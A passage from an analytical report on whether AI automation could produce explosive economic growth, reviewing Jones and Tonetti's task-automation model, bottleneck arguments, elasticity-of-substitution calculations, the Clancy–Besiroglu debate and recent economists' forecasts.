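All the ceilings so far assume a fixed list of slow tasks, but in practice the list gets shorter. People once threshed grain, welded car bodies and typed business letters by hand, and machines now do most of that work. Each time a machine takes over another essential task, the ceiling on output rises, because less of the economy has to move at human speed. So the strength of the bottlenecks reply depends on how far and how quickly the list can shrink.

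### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how productive machines are at them compared with people. A firm gives a task to a machine once that becomes the cheaper way of doing it. They then compare three ways the process could end:

1. Machines never learn to do some of the tasks. Output of everything else eventually becomes so plentiful that only the remaining tasks matter, and growth falls to the pace at which people get better at them.
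2. Machines can do every task at least a little. As wages rise, machines eventually become the cheaper choice everywhere, and growth explodes.
3. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Jones and Tonetti found examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it doesn't.

In the second case, growth can explode without a flood of discoveries because the machines produce more machines and people no longer slow the process down. An economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its machines to wear each year and owns machines worth two and a half years of output, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, increases its stock of machines by 3% a year. If each machine becomes twice as productive, the same investment rate makes the stock grow by 11% a year, and if each becomes four times as productive, by 27%.

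In the third case, the outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks compared with how fast everything else improves. History gives some idea of how fast that share shrinks.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

A firm replaces a worker with a machine at about the point where the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The firm gains later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, a machine that only matched the worker when the firm bought it is twice as productive as the worker after 20 years.

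They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + s × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Here s is capital's share of income, which measures how much of the economy benefits from the faster improvement. The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with every other source of productivity growth. For private business, the sum is roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or 1.2% a year. All of the growth comes from the second term, since the baseline is slightly negative.

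The baseline can be near zero even though people today have more schooling than in 1950, because the official statistics count extra schooling as more labour, so it doesn't appear in TFP. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today probably wouldn't be much better than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

They then imagine that firms stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023, with TFP rising by at most about 12% instead of about 140%. The reason is again Baumol's cost disease: the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from 35% to almost nothing, and the machines' rapid progress would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy. In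 reality, capital's share rose to 42%.

The calculation assumes that machines and people would have improved just as quickly in the frozen economy. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on different things.

This result supports the bottlenecks reply's claim that doing a fixed set of tasks much faster adds little. But it also means that the economy has grown for seventy years mainly by removing bottlenecks, and advocates of explosive growth expect AI to remove them faster.

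### How reliable the automation rates are

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate this. For each industry, it listed at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, then estimated at ten-year intervals how much of each task machines did. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If that rate continued, people would still do about a tenth of the tasks in the 2060s.

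The 87% figure depends heavily on these answers. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The baseline could then explain as much as 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a minimum, but we could no longer infer that from the data.

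The published instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider the "fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the study of agriculture. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times, which would show how much the answers vary but would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

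The value of σ matters less here. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, it would have removed 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research. Automation also speeds up research itself, because research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy.

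Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop at two speeds. In the first simulation, machines keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage is 9.5 points. The table gives the results from the March 2026 draft, which they have since revised.

| | Automation continues as in the past | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
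|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old path in 2060 | infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some tasks |

In the first simulation, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them. The two paths separate only when the share of tasks left to people gets close to 3%. So someone who is sure that full automation is possible could still expect slow growth for the rest of their life.

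Jones and Tonetti call the second simulation a slow explosion because it takes about 40 years. It is still fast by most other standards, with income doubling every seven years by about 2040.

The numbers changed with each version. The January draft put income 19% above its old path in 2060. In Jones's slides from May 2026, the growth rates marked on the first chart are slightly higher than in the March draft (2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%, up from 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9%). On the second chart, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, the highest marked rate rises from 9.6% to 13%.

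These revisions hardly affect the slow forecast for the next few decades, but the forecast for the very long run has changed completely. It depends on a single number, Φ, for the case in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If total output and research spending rise by 1%, income per person eventually rises by Φ per cent as a result. In this report's notation for research,

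Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_people + θ_machines × s/(1 − s))

The two θs are the percentage gains in people's and machines' productivity when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. In the first simulation, λ is 1, β is 3, θ_people is 0.5, θ_machines is 4.13 and s settles at about 0.36, so Φ is about 0.95. The second simulation raises θ_machines to 9.96 and Φ to about 2.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1% and Φ is 0.95, growth settles at 19% a year. So even the simulation that continues the past approaches a growth rate nearly ten times today's, although getting there takes far longer than a century. Growth would settle at 9% if Φ were 0.90 and at 32% if it were 0.97.

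In January Φ was above 1, so historical patterns alone led to an explosion. By March it was below 1. The lower value of σ in the March draft can account for a change of this size. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ based on recent data, in which people improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks and output grows by 3%:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7%/(1 − σ)) / 3%

This gives almost exactly 1 with σ at 0.3, as in March, and 1.3 with σ at 0.5, as in January. Halving the automation rate at σ = 0.3 lowers the result to about 0.6. The evidence is too weak to say whether the economy's value is above or below 1.

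Some of the acceleration in the slow simulation also has little to do with AI. Sources of productivity other than people and machines have apparently reduced growth by 0.6% a year, and the model assumes that this drag fades. Growth rises by only about half a percentage point by 2075, so this assumption could explain a good part of the increase.

### Objections to the simulations

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his objections apply to the March version too.

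The first objection is that researchers in the model cannot aim at bottlenecks, because a single stock of ideas raises productivity at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, the slowest essential task is often the most expensive one, so companies have the most to gain from automating it. But they had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, so the measured automation rate already reflects whatever they achieved. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes it easier to solve the problems that companies already wanted to solve.

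Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also leaves out AI that directly improves AI. A discovery about AI speeds up further AI research only by raising the output of the whole economy, part of which funds research. Coey suggests tracking AI ideas separately. The feedback-loop models described earlier do this for software and hardware, which is one reason they predict much faster change.

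He also proposes adding digital workers, which companies could multiply through investment, and letting people and machines work on a task together. Adding digital workers matters only if they can do tasks that other machines cannot, because machines in the model already replace people completely at the tasks they take over. Letting people and machines work together could matter even if some tasks always need a person. For example, better monitoring equipment could let one nurse look after more patients, but the model doesn't include this kind of improvement within a task. If such gains are common, the last human tasks could speed up by more than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, and the whole economy could grow faster as a result.

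Coey's last objection is that the data may be out of date. The series for private business ends in 2023, and those for computers and software end in 2017. Researchers may now find it easier to retrieve and combine earlier work, or to choose which ideas to test, which would change β and λ. He admits that the evidence for this is still mostly anecdotal. He also quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", and grants that he offers no rival model.

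A more radical objection is that, although σ is low, the model's automation rate is too slow. Earlier machines each did one kind of job, so automating the next task usually required another invention, and the human share shrank by a small percentage each year. An AI system that can learn many kinds of work would not need a new invention for each. In a capable enough robot, it could take over a large group of physical tasks within a few years. Someone who expects such robots around 2030 can accept almost everything else in the model and still forecast growth of 30% a year by 2040.

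Past experience cannot refute this, because no earlier machine was general in that sense. But the evidence for broad ability is much better for computer work than for manual work. Even a technology that works in tests can take a long time to spread. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a driverless car race in 2005.

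### How fast automation has to advance

When σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks, such as the 13% calculated earlier for σ = 1, is not enough to make growth explode. The automated share has to keep rising, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if that share rises fast enough.

How fast is fast enough follows from the earlier formula for workers who move to the remaining tasks. Applied to research, with f as the share of tasks that AI can do and unlimited AI labour, it puts the ceiling on research effort at

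L × (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. At σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people makes this ceiling four times as high.

Meanwhile, discoveries get harder. With λ and β both at 1, research effort has to double each time technology doubles, or growth slows. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort doubles if the share of tasks left to humans falls by 29%. Growth therefore speeds up if each doubling of technology automates more than 29% of the remaining human tasks, and slows down if it automates less.

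The table compares a fall of 40% per doubling with a fall of 20%. At the start, people do half of the tasks and the growth rate of technology is 1.

| Doublings of technology | Human share, falling by 40% each time | Growth rate | Human share, falling by 20% each time | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.9 | 32% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 11% | 2.7 | 26% | 0.48 |
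| 5 | 4% | 5.2 | 16% | 0.29 |

In the last column, AI does 84% of the tasks and has unlimited labour, yet technology grows at less than a third of its initial rate. In the faster case, people's share of the tasks never quite reaches zero, but growth still accelerates. So Karnofsky's missing 1% would prevent an explosion only if it stopped shrinking.

The condition applies to each doubling of technology, however long the doubling takes. If research gets harder more quickly, each doubling has to remove more of the human tasks. If β is 3, as estimated for the US economy, the human share would have to fall by about 65% per doubling instead of 29%.

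### What AI can do and how much of it there is

The table assumes unlimited AI labour, but a company has a limited number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress in AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI labour a given set of chips supplies for those tasks.

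In the simpler software models, a better AI researcher is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The next table shows how capability and efficiency combine in his model when σ is 0.5. Each number is research effort relative to what the same people would supply without AI.

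| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as much AI labour as human labour | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 900 times as much | 4.0 | 92 | 841 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold gain in its efficiency raises research effort only from 3.6 to 4, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. Being able to do more tasks also stops helping if AI labour is scarce. With nine units of AI labour for every unit of human labour, the company can spread all ten units evenly across the tasks once AI can do 90% of them. If AI then learns to do another 9%, the company still has only ten units to spread.

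An explosion with a fixed number of chips and people therefore needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ per cent. Tadepalli's two conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first is the earlier condition for a software feedback loop, with efficiency in place of the general level of software. The second is the speed-of-automation condition from the previous table, where μ had to be above 0.5. The slower kind of progress determines whether growth accelerates, however fast the other is.

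Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every four to seven months. He combines these measurements with data on how long different tasks take people, and assumes a particular mathematical form for the number of very long tasks. For efficiency, he uses published estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same result.

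The left side of the capability condition comes out at 3.45 and that of the efficiency condition at 1.07, both above 1, but the 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli draws values at random to reflect this uncertainty, progress explodes in 49% of the draws. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them.

That is surprising if the bottlenecks reply is right, because it suggests that a shortage of AI labour is a bigger obstacle to faster software research than the tasks AI cannot do. The capability estimate also leaves some room for a lower σ than the 0.61 Tadepalli uses. If σ were 0.3 and everything else stayed the same, 3.45 would fall to about 1.9, which still satisfies the condition.

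However, METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems that an evaluator can set and score, and a research job may include work that is harder to turn into a test. The model also includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and for training new systems, so the 49% doesn't reflect the shortage of chips for experiments discussed earlier. The 49% also applies only to AI research, where the human share may be shrinking much faster than the 1.7% a year estimated for the whole economy.

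The speed of efficiency progress is the most useful missing number, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. An explosion happens in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this speed would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing everything else would remove 24%.

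### Land, energy, laws and the wish for human service

Even if machines could do every task, they would still need space, power and permission to operate, and people would have to want what they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth in their 2023 review, including several of this kind. They conclude that none rules it out, but that uncertainty about regulation, land and energy is a good reason not to be confident.

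Land is the clearest example of a fixed input, because its supply barely grows. Growth can still accelerate if ideas improve quickly enough to make up for this. Suppose doubling every input except land raises output by a factor of 2^k, where k is less than 1. In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth accelerates if k plus the return to research, r, is above 1. They take r to be 0.32 for the US economy, so k only has to exceed 0.68. Fixed inputs could therefore have a weight of almost a third in production without preventing hyperbolic growth.

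This calculation assumes that σ between land and everything else is 1, so the economy can always produce more by using other inputs more intensively. If σ is lower, land becomes a bottleneck like any other. If everything except an input with a 10% cost share became unlimited, the formula for infinite automation implies that output could rise at most tenfold at σ = 0.5 and 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach those limits in about nine and four years, respectively, so the explosive growth would be brief. Better farming and taller buildings could raise the limits by getting more out of the same land.

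The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises Erdil and Besiroglu for relying on a constant r, and predicts that the return to research will fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also cites the historian Ian Morris, who says the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times its present output with current methods. Output would take a century to reach that level at 3.5% annual growth, which leaves time to find other ways of producing things, but only 13 years at 30%.

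Unlike land, energy and equipment can be produced, though not instantly, so they are more likely to limit the speed of growth than its final extent. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if investment takes a few years to turn into working AI and machines, growth in their model is only slightly slower. This result covers ordinary construction delays, but not a case where power stations or mines could expand only at a fixed pace, however much money investors offered.

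Regulation could stop an explosion that was otherwise possible. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could do this by restricting AI itself, but would generally have to cooperate worldwide for a long time. Any country that allowed the technology would gain a great deal, and training AI keeps getting cheaper, which makes a ban harder to enforce. This argument is weaker for rules about particular tasks. A country can require a human doctor, a building permit or a long drug trial without anyone else's agreement, and each such rule can keep an essential task slow there. Growth elsewhere would put pressure on the country to drop these rules, but would not automatically remove them.

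The last limit is what people want to buy. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour before tips, compared with average wages of $2–3 an hour in India. Customers in rich places can afford to pay a person, and some prefer to. Richer people also don't have more hours in the day, so they may run out of time to enjoy more goods. The essay concludes that demand would hold back growth even if AI could imitate workers perfectly.

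Erdil and Besiroglu answer that such objections often don't take seriously the possibility of AI that could flexibly replace people across a wide range of work. Many customers may care less about being served by a person once AI is as good and far cheaper. But if some still insist on a person, better AI cannot remove that bottleneck, because the human is part of what they are buying.

The limit set by human service depends on the share of spending that goes to it. If that share is 10% and σ is 0.5, unlimited supply of everything else would again raise output at most tenfold, as long as the number of people providing the service stayed the same. But that number can grow, unlike the supply of land. If everyone whose old job had disappeared went into human service, ten times as many people would provide it, and the ceiling would be a hundred times today's output.

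## What each side takes to set the pace of progress

Two economists who agree about every slow task, restrictive law and scarce material can still forecast very different growth if they disagree about what sets the pace of progress. Advocates of explosive growth usually think it is the total amount of research effort, so they focus on the fastest-growing part of that effort, AI labour. Defenders of the bottlenecks reply think it is the slowest essential input, so they look for whatever AI speeds up least.

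### The fastest input or the slowest

Which view is right depends on σ. Take a field of research that needs thinking and experiments in equal measure. AI doubles the amount of thinking every year, but the number of experiments grows by only 4% a year. The CES formula gives these results for research effort as a whole:

| σ | Growth in the first year | Growth in the tenth year | Research effort after ten years |
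|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 94% | 276 times the original |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 4% | 3 times |

Research effort ends up growing almost as fast as thinking does if σ is above 1, but slows to the pace of the experiments if σ is below 1. These cases look much alike in the first year, so early gains from AI would be consistent with either view.

US history is ambiguous too. Jones, quoted in Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?*, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change the long-run growth rate either. Slow tasks could explain this, but so could discoveries getting harder to make, in which case the economy may have needed all those inventions just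 to keep growing at 2%.

The two sides mostly agree about full automation. Jones accepts that growth could explode if machines did every task, and Karnofsky's argument requires that they do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a reason to expect full automation eventually. If machines that can do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will one day make them profitable. The two sides differ about how much growth would speed up before full automation and how long the transition would take.

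Some researchers hold a third position, that AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work instead of research.

| | Research effort sets the pace | The slowest input sets the pace | Ordinary work matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress | The total amount of research, by people and AI | Improvement in the essential tasks that lag behind | The amount of work of all kinds that machines can do |
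| What partial automation does | Speeds up research, which then automates more tasks | Brings a limited gain that fades unless more tasks follow | Raises output across many industries |
| When large gains arrive | Soon after AI takes over AI research | Once very few slow tasks remain, perhaps after many decades | Over years or decades, after visible disruption to jobs |
| What evidence would change minds | AI does nearly all AI research, but progress barely speeds up | Growth rises sharply while people still do many essential tasks | Science speeds up dramatically before AI takes over many ordinary jobs |

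### The case for ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend the third position in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They grant that an AI system that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same system would be worth more in ordinary jobs.

Their main evidence is that they can trace little of past growth to research. US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research funded by private firms. Publicly funded research contributed about as much, according to a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Private and public research together explain roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning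 more machines and buildings per worker. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

The 20% figure probably understates the role of research, because better technology also gives firms a reason to buy more machines. Dividing research's contribution by workers' share of income (about 0.6), as in the earlier condition for accelerating growth, raises it to about 0.67 points, or 35% of the growth, which is still less than half.

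Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times as much as 1% more research does. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI should automate whatever the economy pays most for.

But their figures support this only if AI labour is plentiful. The research workforce is so small that even a little AI labour would enlarge it by a large percentage. The table below combines their figures with the two-thirds share of research spending that goes to staff, and assumes σ is 1.

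| AI labour added, compared with all human labour | Gain in output if it does ordinary work | Eventual gain if it all does research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% | 17% |
| 100% | 52% | 28% |

So AI workers would add more to output as researchers at first and in ordinary work later. But the gains from research would take years to arrive, and most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the company that paid for it. AI companies may therefore earn most of their money from ordinary work from the start, as Erdil and Barnett predict.

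They also expect research to be one of the harder jobs to automate fully. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, such as preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications. They judged that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of the tasks, and for only one of the five most important. An AI system that could do the whole job would also need to handle equipment, work with people and manage long projects. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

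This argument is weaker for AI research because it doesn't need tissue samples. Epoch AI instead points to the need for computing power. If σ between researchers and experiments were 0.7, the value one study found for labour and capital in US manufacturing, a software feedback loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

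One published reply gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers earn so much that even expensive AI could replace them profitably. Research tolerates failure better than surgery does, because one brilliant idea can make up for many failed ones. AI research is also lightly regulated, and AI companies know this work better than any other. The reply points out that Erdil and Barnett leave out the feedback loop through chip design. It adds that automated research on chips or weapons could make a country more powerful even if ordinary work added more to its output.

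Another critic objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to measured output. Erdil and Barnett also argued that coding tools had not led to an explosion in research. The critic replies that the tools had only just become good and that many organisations had barely begun to use them. This is a fair objection to their evidence, but it does not show that better tools will cause an explosion.

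### Automating production or research alone

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from theory, by comparing an economy that automates only production with one that automates only research.

When machines can do all production, the supply of workers no longer limits how fast they can build more machines. In the earlier example, the stock of machines grew by 27% a year once each machine was four times as productive. If people also keep inventing better machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

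Scarce land would slow growth less than one might expect, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model with fixed land, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 1, and long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 minus capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% with today's capital share of a third. If machines did all the work and capital's share rose to 95%, growth would be 20%.

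Automating only research has a smaller effect in the long run. People still have to produce goods, including the machines that do the research, so the supply of automated researchers grows only as fast as output. If population grows at rate n, long-run growth in income per person rises from n·r to n·r/(1 − r), where r, the return to research, is below 1. The table shows the results when n is 1%.

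| Return to research, r | Long-run growth with human researchers | With automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, the usual estimate for the US economy | 0.33% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 3/5, an estimate that corrects for the falling average ability of researchers | 0.6% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Above 1, as estimated for chips and some software | above 1% a year | growth explodes |

The 3/5 estimate is relevant because AI companies could copy their best researcher, whereas countries that expand research have to hire less able people.

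Even at r = 1/3, a burst of fast growth could come first. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has today, and the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling every ten months.

Other models include further reasons why faster research might not last. A company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. If automated research made replacements arrive sooner, each invention would earn less, and companies might invest less in research. Some discoveries also depend on information that people gain only by making and using things, so even millions of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce that information.

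These results hold when only research is automated. But Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to bring forward the automation of production, which would make the acceleration permanent. Their finding therefore does not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects automated researchers to solve robotics.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

People who accept the same growth theory can still disagree sharply. In their 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy put the probability of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Tamay Besiroglu put it at 65%. Both estimates were conditional on the arrival of AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do, which Besiroglu considered about 80% likely this century. By explosive growth they meant the usual tenfold increase in the growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy noted that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary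 progress, enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

Both sides agreed that explosive growth most likely requires automation to speed up or to become complete. Clancy used a simple model to explain why growth had not exploded already. If machines take over 1% of research tasks every year, each remaining task gets about 1% more people. If discoveries also get harder, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. Companies also spend far more on research than they used to, but growth has not risen. Clancy saw no reason why mental work should be different.

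Besiroglu answered that AI, unlike earlier machines, could take over many tasks at once, and that companies can buy more computing power much faster than a country can train more engineers. He expected the world to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for 20%.

Besiroglu thought output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100 even if a quarter of all tasks remained impossible for AI. If those tasks account for a quarter of costs, the earlier formula for workers who change jobs gives a gain of that size when σ is between about 0.4 and 0.7. At σ = 0.3, the gain is at most about sevenfold. A sevenfold gain would add about 22% a year to growth if it took ten years, but only 4% a year if it took 50. So the length of the transition matters at least as much to their disagreement as the size of the gain.

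Clancy expected a long transition because of "a billion little bottlenecks", including regulation and people's limited free time. A robot might also have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice, because nobody has recorded how to do them. In advertising, politics and patent disputes, better AI on one side may cancel out better AI on the other. He thought these bottlenecks could together prevent explosive growth, but did not think any one of them would.

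Besiroglu replied that a scarce material could hold back growth only if it were vital, hard to replace and very hard to produce in larger amounts. He also argued that engineers could save time by testing tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one after another. Clancy considered such answers speculative. He thought some might prove right, but that growth would explode only if enough of them did.

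They also differed over how far to trust economic models. Clancy doubted that the models could make good numerical forecasts so far outside past experience. He added that if reasoning is too weak to predict such a future, a technology that supplies more reasoning may change the world less than people expect. Besiroglu gave more weight to the models and to past accelerations in growth, though he thought any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

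Besiroglu's later work still suggests that growth could be fast. In GATE, an Epoch model he helped develop, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. At the end of the debate, Clancy suggested meeting again once income per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

### Intelligence as a mind or as a set of tools

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of this disagreement to two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean an individual's mental abilities or the ability to achieve many kinds of goals. A civilisation's ability to achieve goals depends on all its tools, including microscopes, mines and power stations, as well as on how well its members think.

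Vinding describes two models at opposite ends of a spectrum. In one, individual mental ability is by far the main limit on progress, so the economy could double within months or weeks once machines surpass people. In the other, mental ability is one limit among many, and growth continues roughly as before even if AI surpasses people at all mental work. Vinding finds the second more plausible.

He argues that human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and culture have changed enormously. Each generation of tools has helped people build the next, so a kind of self-improvement has long been under way without any single machine that improves itself. Computers have also been far better than people at some mental tasks for decades, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

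This history fits the other view too. There are far more brains than there used to be, even if they are no bigger, and in Kremer's theory more people have more ideas. Population growth has also slowed since the 1960s, which could explain part of the fall in economic growth. Computers calculate superbly but still do only some of the work of research. Vinding himself calls each sign of slowing growth only weak evidence against a future explosion.

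Vinding's contrast works best against the claim that better thinking alone would be enough. It is a weaker objection to AI that can also run laboratories and build power stations, because the set of tools could then expand without human labour. Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model appears earlier, does not fit neatly into either of Vinding's models. He doubts that a single AI system will improve itself explosively, but he still expects very fast growth from an economy full of machines. Erdil and Barnett's position is similar.

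### What economists and AI researchers forecast

Most published forecasts are far below explosive growth:

- The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect the US economy to grow by less than 2% a year over the next decade, according to *AI's phony war?*, and Goldman Sachs expects just over 2%. The same essay cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.
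- The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add up to half a point a year to world growth over ten years, raising it from 3% to 3.5%, as reported by Moyo, in *El fantasma de una desaceleración impulsada por la IA*.
- An OECD economist, Matthias Schief, expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimates that existing AI models could add about 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth if businesses used them throughout the economy. Kwon (2026), in *AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승*, reported both figures from a meeting of American economists.

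McCrory's estimate is about 25 times Acemoglu's, although the two estimates may not measure quite the same kind of productivity. McCrory said bottlenecks could make his figure too high and better AI could make it too low.

The survey by Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, so the typical AI specialist did not expect explosive growth either. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

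The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% probability. The experts expected growth to rise to around 4% a year if it happened. Because the scenario covers many tasks but not all, this forecast fits the bottlenecks reply but doesn't show what the experts would expect from full automation.

Other sceptics give figures that imply a similar rate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Ghosts of Electricity, Substack, 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Goldin, in *Del auge de la IA al colapso económico*, argues that manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the US economy, so doubling their productivity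 would raise total output by only 20%. Spread over ten years, that increase would still add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the current US rate.

Economists' opinions may have shifted since the survey. *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a 2026 conference at Brown University in honour of Peter Howitt, a 2025 Nobel laureate in economics. It reports that scepticism had fallen drastically since the previous November and that most economists who study the subject systematically now consider "exponential" growth possible. "Exponential" presumably means much faster here, since steady growth of 2% is also exponential. The article does not say how many economists changed their minds.

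The forecasts at the conference were still cautious. Charles Jones presented a simulation in which US growth rises to 3.2% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2075, with no explosion until about 2150. Income per person in 2050 would be only 15% above its current trend.

A public statement from July 2026 is better evidence that economists take large effects seriously. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Acemoglu supported it despite his very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, but his published comment was about reducing risks and helping workers and included no new growth forecast. According to a press article quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still saw little evidence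 that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could.

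## What has happened where AI already does part of the work

No economy has yet automated all of its research, but in several cases one task has become far faster while others have not. Both sides expect small overall gains in such cases, so the size of the gain is weak evidence for either side. The length of time each slow task stayed slow is more useful evidence.

### Computing since the 1970s

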